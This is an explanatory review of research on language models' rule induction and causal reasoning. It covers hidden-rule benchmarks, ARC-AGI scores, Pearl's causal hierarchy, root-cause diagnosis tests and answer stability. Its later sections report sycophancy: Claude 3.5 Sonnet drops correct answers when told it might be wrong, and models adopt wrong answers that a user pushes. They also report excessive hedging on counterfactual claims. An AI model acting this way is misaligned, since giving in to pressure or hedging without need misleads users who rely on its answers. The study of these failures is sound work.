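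The models also tended to produce short rules. In one comparison, none of the seven found a valid rule with more than three logical operators ("and", "or", "not") under the standard procedure. When the researchers asked for rules of a particular length, Grok-4 found 17% of the long ones, but some other models did worse overall. Tripling the number of attempts didn't reliably help. Not all of the missed rules matter, though, because Chen and colleagues count equivalent rules separately, such as "not both parents have it" and "the mother lacks it or the father lacks it".

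When many rules fit the examples, one response is to ask for the simplest. Sun and Saparov hid facts about invented worlds and asked models to recover them. They score an explanation by the average number of observations each hypothesis helps to explain, divided by the same average for the hidden facts. In their example, three hidden facts, including "all rodents are mammals", each help to explain three observations, so the ideal average is three. A model might instead offer five hypotheses, with separate ones for rats and squirrels and an unnecessary one about cats. The counts for these five hypotheses add up to ten, an average of two, so the score is two divided by three, or 0.67.

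When a world had one level of categories and one hidden fact, every model tested found it more than 80% of the time. With several hidden facts, accuracy for nearly all of these models fell from above 80% with one level to below 50% with two, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the older Llama 3 70B, but they still often explained all the observations without finding the simplest explanation. Common mistakes included reversing a rule ("all mammals are cats") and offering an observation as its own explanation.

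Simplicity can settle these puzzles because each puzzle's text fixes the vocabulary. Goodman's emeralds show that a different vocabulary can change which rule looks simple. Outside a puzzle, the simplest explanation may also be false. For example, a disease that affects rats and squirrels might not affect other rodents.

### Right predictions from the wrong rule

Another way to check a rule is to try it on a new case, but a single case is a weak check, as the false rule about triangles and their perimeters showed. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, measured how weak it can be, using 100 hidden rules for transforming lists of numbers. A typical rule removes repeats and sorts from largest to smallest, turning 7, 2, 7, 91, 19, 19, 5, 44 into 91, 44, 19, 7, 5, 2.

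Their system used GPT-4o in three stages:

1. GPT-4o wrote 64 candidate rules for each set of examples.
2. It condensed them into eight.
3. It turned the eight into programs, ran these on the examples and revised the ones that failed. The best program then faced one new list.

This got 48.7% of the new lists right, close to the 52.1% people got in an earlier study. GPT-4o got 35.9% when asked for a program directly.

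However, a model judge found that 45.4% of the programs that passed the test didn't match the true rule. For example, if the new list contains no repeats, a program that only sorts will pass. In about a third of the successful trials, none of the 64 candidate rules was correct. The judge could be wrong in some cases, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The condensing stage also lost 26% of the correct rules that the first stage had found.

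Stating a rule can be harder than using it. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on biology and chemistry tasks, such as translating DNA with an invented genetic code that they had to work out from examples. Scores generally fell when the models had to write down the rule before applying it. A correct prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model can state the rule, which is what a user who asks for an explanation wants.

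### When written reasoning made the answers worse

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed eight models records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to state the rules. The games mixed ordinary rules with invented ones. One chess piece, for example, moved any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged whether each model's description matched the real rule.

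Most models described the ordinary rules correctly more than 90% of the time. On the invented rules, the four reasoning models did worse than the other four. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 found one of the chess rules 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models did so less than 25% of the time.

Jin and colleagues sorted the reasoning models' mistakes into three kinds. The last column gives the figures for DeepSeek-R1's 1,109 errors on chess.

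| Failure | What goes wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | The model asks itself the wrong question, for example about an irrelevant feature | 5.8% |
| Solving | It asks a sensible question and gets the answer wrong | 86.9% |
| Summary | It stops too early, or continues too long before settling on an answer | 7.3% |

More than half of the solving errors came from needless arithmetic, such as treating pieces or card suits as numbers. In the rest, the model generalised from too few moves or invented a constraint.

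To explain how mistakes build up, Jin and colleagues describe reasoning as a series of steps, each of which changes the error e in the model's belief to (1 − γα)e − γε. Here α measures how relevant the step's question is, γ how far the model moves its belief, and ε the random error in its answer. If γ is 0.5, a fully relevant question (α = 1) halves the old error, an irrelevant one (α = 0) leaves it unchanged, and a misleading one (α = −1) increases it by half. In all three cases, the answer also introduces new random error.

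They also derive an ideal number of steps, after which more reasoning makes the answer worse. Such a number exists only if later steps are worse than earlier ones. If α is positive and all the settings stay constant, the expected squared error approaches a fixed level without changing direction.

Model size could also explain part of the gap between the two groups of models, because two of the four reasoning models, including the version of DeepSeek-R1 in the test, were far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Changing how the same models reasoned gives better evidence that the form of the reasoning mattered. When Jin and colleagues gave them a fixed sequence of steps, worked examples and a limit of 1,000 tokens, accuracy on several invented chess and dice rules rose by 20% to 40%.

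Later results don't support a general claim that reasoning harms induction. The best players in FalsifyBench were reasoning models, and in HypoSpace reasoning models found more of the valid answers than other models did. Some of the individual failures persist. GPT-5.2-Chat's rules about vowels resemble the irrelevant features and invented constraints in the earlier games. The later tests used different tasks, so we can't tell from them how often a current model would misjudge the chess rules.

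### Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI

The best-known tests of induction for AI are the ARC-AGI series, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then do the same to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the solver must find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, among others:

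| Model | Listed (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has been very fast. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solves most of the grid puzzles but almost none of the games, so a model that can find a rule in given examples can't necessarily find one by experiment.

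Part of the rise in scores comes from how the tests are run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes between moves, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6. GPT-6.2's perfect score also relied on having its reasoning preserved, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of the levels, so it wasn't winning by trying every possible action.

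Smaller systems have also improved. In the yearly competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware, the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 24% in 2025 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) and 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its agents use short bursts of actions to test hypotheses about a game, and they keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses.

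These scores show that the best models can infer unfamiliar rules from very little data, but the scores also depend on how the designers chose the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two members of the public solved, which filters out puzzles whose intended rule wouldn't occur to people. The answer key therefore reflects which rules people find natural. A model that scores 95.8% largely shares those preferences, which is useful because the examples alone couldn't have supplied them. But the same preferences might not pick out the right rule in, say, cell biology.

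### When nobody knows the rule

Someone can mark the answers in each of these tests because the designer knows the hidden rule or can list the rules that fit the examples. The tests differ in who chooses the examples and in what earns credit.

| Test | Who chooses the examples | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| FalsifyBench | The designers choose three, then the model chooses | Naming the hidden category |
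| HypoSpace | The designers | Any rule that fits, and as many of them as possible |
| Sun and Saparov's worlds | The designers | The hidden facts, with partial credit for other explanations |
| List rules | The designers | The right output for one new list |
| Hidden-rule games | The designers | A description that a model judge accepts |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | The designers | The right output grid |
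| ARC-AGI-3 | The model, by acting | Finishing levels in few actions |

Suppose the café owner gives a model two years of daily sales and asks what pattern they follow, and the model replies that sales fall on wet days. Like the question about March, this one has no answer key. Nobody can list every rule that fits the sales data, and the true pattern may depend on something the owner never recorded. An expert could rate how plausible the reply sounds, but that judgment would draw on more than the data. In the same way, "all emeralds are green" sounds more plausible than its rival, even though the observed emeralds fit both.

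The owner can still learn something from the designed tests, which measure whether a model's rules fit the data, whether it can think of alternatives, and whether it looks for cases that could prove it wrong. The sales question requires all three. A model that does them badly when the hidden rule is short and the data are clean is unlikely to do them well with two years of untidy records. Success is weaker evidence, because the model's sense of which rules are natural may still not suit cafés. ARC Prize expresses a similar reservation about its games, which have fixed goals and always respond in the same way to the same action.

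The owner can check the reply by writing the rule down and comparing it with the next two months of sales. If sales hold up on wet days, the rule is wrong or needs an exception. If they fall, the figures fit the rule, but they also fit every other rule that predicted them. For example, if all the wet days were also cold, the rule could be "Sales fall on cold days" instead. A cold, dry day could distinguish the two rules, but the owner won't know to watch for one until they ask the model which other rules fit.

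## Why is a causal explanation hard to confirm?

The café owner can test the rule "sales fall on wet days" by checking sales on future wet days. Testing "sales fell last Tuesday because it rained" is harder, because the owner can't observe what sales would have been that Tuesday without the rain.

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels. Suppose the café's owner sometimes puts a sign out on the pavement.

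| Level | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often is the café busy when the sign is out? | Records of ordinary days |
| Intervention | How often would it be busy if the sign were out every day? | An experiment |
| Counterfactual | It was busy on Friday with the sign out. Would it have been busy without it? | Friday again, without the sign |

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches the hierarchy's three levels to seeing, doing and imagining. "Why did this happen?" belongs to the third level because any answer implies a counterfactual.

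A structural causal model describes a system by giving each variable a mechanism, which computes it from other variables and from background factors such as the weather. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a fixed value, so that the sign, for example, goes out every day regardless of the owner's usual habits. A counterfactual keeps the background factors as they were on one particular day, makes the same replacement, and computes the outcome again. Anyone with the complete model could calculate the answers to questions at all three levels, but people usually have only some of the data that the mechanisms produced.

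### One set of records, three possible causes

Let X be 1 on days when the sign is out and Y be 1 on days when the café is busy. Each is 1 on half of all days. The café is busy on 60% of the days with the sign and 40% of the days without it, so 100 typical days look like this:

| | Busy | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Sign out | 30 | 20 |
| No sign | 20 | 30 |

At least three stories produce exactly these numbers.

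- **X causes Y.** The sign attracts customers and raises the chance of a busy day from 40% to 60%.
- **Y causes X.** When the café fills up, the owner is more likely to put the sign out, and does so on 60% of busy days and 40% of quiet ones.
- **A hidden factor causes both.** The sun shines on half of all days, and the owner puts the sign out only then. The café is busy on 60% of sunny days and 40% of the others, with or without a sign.

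Now the owner puts the sign out every day. If the first story is true, the café will be busy on 60% of days. If either of the others is true, it will be busy on 50%, as before, because the sign has no effect. Ten more years of the same records would make the four numbers more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the stories. Knowing that the sign always goes out before the first customer arrives would count against the second story, but the table doesn't include that fact.

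The association can even be the opposite of the causal effect. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. Some patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps them but harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, which resistant patients usually have, so most of the people who take it are people it helps.

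### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are the normal case. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every structural causal model, unlimited data from one level alone cannot settle every question at the next level up, because some answers differ between models that fit all the data. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution would have zero chance of being an exception.

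The café illustrates the step from association to intervention, and a medical trial can illustrate the step from intervention to counterfactual. Suppose the trial finds that half the patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it, and one treated patient has died. The treatment may do nothing, in which case this patient would have died anyway. Or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have recovered, in which case this patient would have lived without it. Both explanations predict a 50% recovery rate in each group, so a larger trial couldn't show which is correct.

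There are exceptions. If X is a coin flip and Y always copies X, every model that fits the observations and the experiments gives the same counterfactual answers. The theorem also doesn't rule out causal knowledge in general, because people can often reach a higher level by adding assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables can affect which. An answer that depends on such a diagram is only as well supported as the diagram.

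### From a trial to a single day

Suppose the owner now runs a proper trial, tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to put the sign out. The café is busy on 60% of the days with the sign and 40% of the days without it, so the sign does attract customers. On Friday the sign was out and the café was busy. Was it busy because of the sign?

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study this kind of question. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. To work it out for the café, we can sort every 100 days into four kinds, according to what would happen with and without the sign:

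- *a* days are busy either way
- *b* days are busy only with the sign
- *c* days are busy only without it, perhaps because the sign blocks the pavement
- *d* days are quiet either way

The trial shows that a + b = 60 and a + c = 40, and the four numbers add up to 100. Therefore b = 60 − a, c = 40 − a and d = a. None of them can be negative, so a can be anything from 0 to 40. The busy days with the sign out are of the first two kinds, so the probability that the sign was necessary is b/(a + b), or (60 − a)/60.

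| Busy either way | Busy only with sign | Busy only without | Quiet either way | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 2/3 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 1/3 |

Every row fits the trial's results exactly. A model that attributes each busy day in the trial to the sign could be right every time or only one time in three, and we can't tell which from those results. Running the same trial for more days won't help.

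Let p be the chance of the outcome with the cause and q the chance without it. The probability of necessity is at least (p − q)/p, or zero if that is negative, and at most 1 or (1 − q)/p, whichever is smaller. Tian and Pearl report that these bounds are sharp, which means nobody can narrow them without further assumptions or other data.

If we assume the sign never drives customers away, then c is 0 and the answer is exactly one third. This assumption is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it, because every row of the table fits the results.

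The difference matters in court, where the standard is often "more probable than not". According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often asked whether an exposure more than doubled the risk. If it did, and the exposed and unexposed groups don't otherwise differ, the probability of necessity must be above one half. The sign multiplies the chance of a busy day by only 1.5, so it would fail this test, even though the probability of necessity could still be as high as 1.

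### When more kinds of data help

These bounds apply to days when a coin toss determined whether the sign was used. On ordinary days the owner decides, so the days with the sign may contain a different mix of the four kinds, and the trial alone sets no limits for them. But if the ordinary records also show 60% and 40%, combining them with the trial gives the same range as before, from one third to 1.

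Sometimes combining experimental and observational data settles the question. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with a hypothetical lawsuit over the death of a patient who chose to take a drug.

| Deaths per 1,000 people | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| Free choice | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer points to the trial, which shows only a small increase in deaths. The trial implies that if none of the 2,000 people who chose for themselves had taken the drug, 28 would have died, or 14 per 1,000. But 28 people who refused the drug did die, which accounts for all the expected deaths. None of those who took it would therefore have died without it, so the drug killed both of the users who died. The probability of necessity is 1, whereas the usual formula for excess risk, applied to the trial alone, would have given 12.5%.

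*Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a study of 192 breast-cancer patients by Kuroki and Cai. They bounded the share of patients for whom the treatment decides the outcome, which corresponds to *b* in the café example. The range was 0 to 23.7% for the patients as a whole, and 0 to 16.8% when they first grouped the patients by other recorded characteristics. Grouping narrowed the range but didn't rule out zero. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such ranges by using what is known about the causal structure, even if the causal diagram is incomplete.

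The correct answer to "was it the sign?" can therefore be a range, when nobody knows enough to justify a definite yes. Chang and Chang propose that an AI system record the bounds in such cases and defer the decision. A grader who expects a single cause would probably mark down a range.

### CausalT3 and its answer key

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) tested language models at all three levels using CausalT3, a set of 454 short scenarios, each with a causal claim to judge. Graduate students who had studied causal inference agreed on the correct labels.

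At the first level, the models had to decide whether the evidence in a scenario supported a causal link.

| Model | Valid links accepted | Invalid links rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid causal links, though it would have scored 96% on a test made up only of false claims. In one scenario, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat, and the sulphur ignites. Haiku rejected the claim that striking the match caused it to light, because oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary. But the match wouldn't have lit without the strike either, which makes the strike a cause in the ordinary sense.

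The exact percentages are less certain. Chang calculates the margins of error from 50 valid claims per model, but the dataset description lists only 50 first-level scenarios across both kinds.

At the second level, Chang asked the models whether a piece of reasoning about an intervention was valid, then told them their answer might be wrong and asked them to think again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 96.7% of the time at first, but abandoned three quarters of its correct answers and finished at 27.3%. GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its correct answers and went from 87.8% to 84.5%. Sonnet also corrected all of its wrong answers, but there were only two labels, so any change to a wrong answer made it right. Sonnet seems to have been switching answers when challenged more than rechecking them.

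The third level has 100 counterfactual claims, and a model could call each one valid, invalid or conditional. "Conditional" means the scenario leaves out something the answer depends on. GPT-4-Turbo rejected 75% of the invalid claims and the newer GPT-5.2 only 20%, apparently because GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. Chang calls this a "Scaling Paradox", in which a more capable model does worse because it hedges.

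The evidence for that is weak. In one scenario, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. The claim is that the light would have stayed off if she hadn't pressed it, and the correct answer is listed as "conditional", since something else might have turned it on. In another, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps. The claim has the same form, but here Chang presents GPT-5.2's "conditional" as a failure. The reported error rates are also inconsistent. In a breakdown of the third-level results, 59.5% of GPT-5.2's answers are correct and 15% are excessive hedging. If it really answered "conditional" 92% of the time, at least 32.5% of its answers must have been wrong hedges, not 15%.

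GPT-5.2 may well hedge too much, but the labels at this level depend on how much an annotator is willing to assume about buttons, and Chang acknowledges that such judgements are partly subjective.

Chang also tried a remedy that needs no answer key. A model judge sent answers back if they contradicted the reasoning given for them, and GPT-5.2 then answered "conditional" less often. But the judge checks only for consistency, so, as Chang points out, a model that reasons wrongly but consistently will pass.

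### Causal questions with fixed labels

If causal reasoning were the main source of difficulty, models should do badly on causal questions even when the answer format is fixed and the answer key is sound. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of this by giving four models 80 pairs of a medical report and a statement, 20 for each of four types of reasoning. The models had to say whether the report supported the statement, contradicted it or left it open.

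The researchers compared ordinary prompts with a system that first identified the type of reasoning and then supplied rules for it. A verifier, which was the same kind of model with different instructions, checked each answer. These are averages over the four models:

| Type of reasoning | Correct answers, ordinary prompt | Verifier accuracy | Verifier accuracy, type given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution: does the evidence show that the treatment worked? | 49% | 76% | 89% |
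| Weighing evidence: which of several conflicting claims holds? | 25% | 73% | 70% |
| Judging risk: how likely and how serious is the harm? | 30% | 68% | 80% |
| Compositional grounding: do drug, dose, schedule and patient fit together? | 10% | 33% | 56% |

Average scores in every column were highest on the causal items and lowest on the compositional items. The best single verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 98% on causal attribution and 49.1% on compositional grounding. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher on weighing evidence than on causal attribution, but their lowest scores were also on compositional grounding.

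The verifier figures need caution because, in every cell, they are identical to the share of first answers that were correct. A verifier that approved every answer would produce this match, and so would a mix-up between two sets of results. The study therefore gives little evidence about checking answers as distinct from producing them. Causal attribution also ranks first in the first column, which doesn't have this problem.

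The causal items are easier than their name suggests. In one, a report lists mild side effects in 4 of 12 patients, and the model must judge the statement that the drug was effective and well tolerated. The correct label is "left open", because the report has no data on whether patients improved. A model can reach that label by checking for a comparison group or a measurement of benefit, without working out what the drug did. A typical compositional item describes an elderly leukaemia patient given 120 mg/m² of fludarabine daily for 14 days. A model has to know that the standard course is 25 mg/m² daily for five days, and then combine the dose, the schedule and the patient's age.

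So a causal question can be among the easier ones if it has a fixed label and a clear rule for choosing it. The four models date from 2025 or earlier and there are only 20 items of each type, so the exact gaps mean little. But if causal content made a task hard, we would expect the opposite order.

A fixed answer format can't be the whole explanation either, because someone still has to know which option is correct. The clinical questions have a reliable answer key because they ask what a report supports, and whoever writes the key can read the report. A question about what actually caused an event needs another source for its answer key.

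### Failures that somebody caused on purpose

Engineers can supply one by causing the event themselves. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, did this with two applications that run on groups of servers, an online shop and a train-ticket service. Each of their 754 cases went through the same steps:

1. They confirmed that the system was working.
2. They introduced one of 57 types of fault.
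3. They checked that the expected failure appeared.
4. They saved the logs, settings and measurements.
5. A model received a description of the symptom, queried the saved data, and named the faulty component and the type of fault from fixed lists.

The best of eleven models got both parts right in 78% of cases for the shop and 68% for the ticket service.

Newer models do well on a similar task. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 failures with known causes from eight public datasets and asked models to name the faulty component. Random guessing would be right about 5.5% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, named the right component first in 87.0% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 86.7% and the smaller GPT-6 Luna in 68.9%. The stronger models were also more consistent. Over three runs with either Codex or a database-query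 tool, Luna solved about a third of the cases in some runs but not in others, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol.

In one of these cases, the shop's inventory service stopped receiving requests, so it produced no errors, while the shopping cart that depended on it produced hundreds of them. A program that followed the errors identified the cart as the cause. Luna found the inventory service because the cart's log recorded refused connections to it. Although the investigation was open-ended and the question was causal, a program could check the answer by comparing service names.

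Naming the correct cause is only part of a causal explanation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis without collecting all the evidence needed to support it in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket-service cases. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) mapped how each fault spread from service to service, then used the maps to analyse 5,000 diagnostic runs. Even when the AI agents named the right source, they were better at listing the affected services than at identifying which had affected which. The paper also cites the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark, which reports 76.0% for identifying a correct source and 61.5% for following a verified path from it. *DataTrace* (2026) looks for the same weakness in diagnoses of data-processing systems. It works out the correct causal chain mechanically from records of which data came from which, and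 flags a right answer not supported by that chain as a lucky guess.

### What makes these causes checkable

As in the tests with hidden rules, whoever sets the problem knows what they put in it. That isn't enough to confirm a cause, because a fault can be present without causing a failure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) describes 9,152 introduced faults, of which only 1,430 (16%) became validated failure cases.

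The system can also be compared with its healthy state moments before the fault. Little else changed in between, so that state is a good approximation of what would have happened without the fault. Computers are useful here because they are close to the theorem's exception, in which one variable strictly determines another. They don't meet it fully, since Wang and colleagues note that the same fault can differ in severity from one live run to the next. Saving the system's state ensures that every model investigates the same failure.

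Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and kept 348. They dropped 69 because the system was already behaving oddly before the fault, and 56 because neither a program nor a model judge could find any trace of the fault in the data. They also excluded cases with several faults at once. These rules make the scoring fair, but they remove many of the situations that make real failures hard to explain. A score of 87% therefore applies only to single faults that left evidence in a previously healthy system, and an engineer investigating a real failure doesn't know in advance whether it is of that kind.

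The café's bad March would probably not pass the screening. The road closure wasn't an experiment, and trade in February may have been unusual too. If a rival café opened in the same month, Bi and colleagues would have to exclude the case because it had two possible causes, even if the roadworks caused the drop in trade.

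## How much does stability differ between kinds of task?

No study seems to have given the same models geometry problems, open questions about rules and open questions about causes, and graded the answers in comparable ways. It should be easy to find out which kind of answer changes most, because anyone can ask a model the same question twenty times and see how much the answers differ. This works even when the person asking can't check the answer, as with the café owner's question about the bad March.

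Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Beyond Scalars*. They gave the same models four sets of structured problems, such as school mathematics, and two sets they call open-ended, about social situations and fables. They tracked how a model's internal numbers changed as it wrote its reasoning, and used the shape of that path to predict whether the answer was right. For one small model, the method ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 87% of the time on the structured sets, and 72% and 75% of the time on the open-ended ones. But both open-ended sets are multiple choice, and these figures measure how well the method predicts whether an answer is right, not whether the answer would change on another run.

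The other evidence comes from studies that each cover a part of the range.

### Thirty runs of the same test

Potatmitis and colleagues compared ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and compared twelve models using one simple prompt. Their six tasks were an arithmetic puzzle, programming, questions that need facts from several documents, university science problems, a very hard general exam, and sonnets with a fixed rhyme scheme and three required words. They ran every combination thirty times.

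On the document questions, the best strategy outscored the second-best in 77% of paired runs, and the best model outscored the second-best model in 88%. In a single paired run, the better strategy would therefore fail to score higher nearly a quarter of the time.

Some of this variation comes from the size of the test. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of a score on n questions can be as high as 50/√n percentage points, which is 5 points for the 100 document questions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that one small model's scores differed by more than 20 points over 64 runs on AIME'24, but by only about five points over 16 runs on OlympiadBench. Both tests consist of competition mathematics problems, but AIME'24 has 30 and OlympiadBench has hundreds. Two tests of the same kind of reasoning can therefore look very different in stability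 because of their size.

The six tasks also differ in other ways. Run-to-run variation differed most between models on the hard exam, where the noisiest model varied about 32 times as much as the steadiest. The exam had only 50 questions, and a model judge graded the answers. Potatmitis and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have added some of the variation.

The study's clearest result about checking comes from an arithmetic puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24. Some strategies ask the model to rate partial solutions and then continue with the best ones. When exact checks replaced the model's ratings, average scores rose and the runs varied less. The model and the puzzles were the same, so checking partial solutions exactly can make a checkable task more stable. Improving the prompts and allowing more reasoning didn't reduce the variation.

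### Easy questions in four versions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, grouped into 136 families of four related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and solved every family of prompts at least once. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across runs and versions, the same five averaged 85.8%. Part of that drop would occur even if errors were independent, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. For the weakest model, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently was 80 percentage points.

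Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. A person can check how many mugs are steaming by looking at the picture. A task that is easy to check can therefore still be unstable if the model can't reliably take in the information it needs.

The exam provides almost no evidence about causal and counterfactual reasoning. Only two families, or 8 of the 544 prompts, test it, so a model's consistency score on these families can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers also built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, which favours questions that models answer inconsistently. Models' answers to ordinary easy questions are probably more stable.

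### Deduction and missing facts

A comparison within one subject can remove some of these differences. *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026) contains 40,886 true-or-false questions about dynamical systems, which change over time by a fixed rule. A simple example starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with r × x × (1 − x). When r is 3.5, the values settle into a cycle of four. When r is just above 3.57, they become chaotic, which means that tiny differences in the starting value grow until long-range prediction fails.

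Thomas scored the models with a correlation that is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if the model does no better than guessing, and −1 if every answer is wrong. These are averages over ten models:

| Kind of question | Number of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from stated premises | 1,758 | 0.52 |
| Chains of two to six steps | 6,000 | 0.48 |
| A single fact about a system | 25,307 | 0.32 |
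| Reworded questions | 4,139 | 0.25 |
| Regime change: is the system chaotic at this setting? | 68 | 0.05 |

Questions about deduction and about regime change both have a definite answer that a program could find. But a deduction question contains everything the model needs, while a regime question requires it to recall a threshold such as 3.57 or do a calculation. Most of the models could write only 16 tokens, which left no room for a calculation. The result therefore doesn't establish Thomas's broader conclusion that models can learn from text to follow rules but not to reason about numerical settings.

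There are also only 68 regime questions, so a model that guessed on all of them would score between −0.24 and 0.24 about 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.17. Thomas takes this as a sign that the model had learned rules of thumb that are reliably wrong, but chance could easily produce that score.

Thomas also concludes that models know many facts but fail to recall them when the question is reworded. However, the models scored only 0.32 on single facts, and their score of 0.25 on reworded questions is not much lower. Measuring stability requires comparing the answers to each question with the answers to its own rewording. Thomas also used a temperature of 0 for every model that allowed it, so the scores don't measure how much answers vary between runs.

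*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The stronger models coped well with rewording, spelling mistakes and changes of layout. But every model fell below 80% of its normal accuracy when the text contained conflicting instructions. All four also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, typically calculating an answer instead of objecting.

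Written proofs are another exception to the idea that models are stable on checkable tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that even the best models it tested were severely unstable when writing proofs. The models could often judge correctly whether a single step followed, but failed to use that ability in a longer proof.

### Holding an answer under pressure

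A model's answer can also change because the user disagrees with it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 200 questions with reasoning switched off. After the model's first reply, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times. The study measured how often a model that hadn't already agreed with the user's answer had adopted it by the end.

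| What the user pushed | What it takes to check it | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | Looking up a fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to an easily checked puzzle question | One clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a hard-to-check puzzle question | Combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| An exact figure that nobody can know | No check exists | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | No check exists | 13.1% |
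| A personal choice | No check exists | 77.0% |

The puzzle results are the most useful for comparing tasks because each easily checked question was paired with a hard-to-check one that used the same puzzle and list of clues, which kept the subject and text length the same. A program found the smallest number of clues needed to refute the user's answer, and models gave in more often when that number was higher.

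A statistical model of all these outcomes had a fit of 0.523, on a scale where 0 means that the factors explain nothing. Removing the kind of task lowered the fit by 0.485, removing the model family by 0.139, and removing the user's tactic, such as plain repetition or an appeal to authority, by 0.009. Each drop includes the factor's interactions with the others, so the drops overlap and don't add up to the total fit. Some of the task effect comes from personal choices, where agreeing with the user isn't necessarily a mistake, unlike in the matched puzzles.

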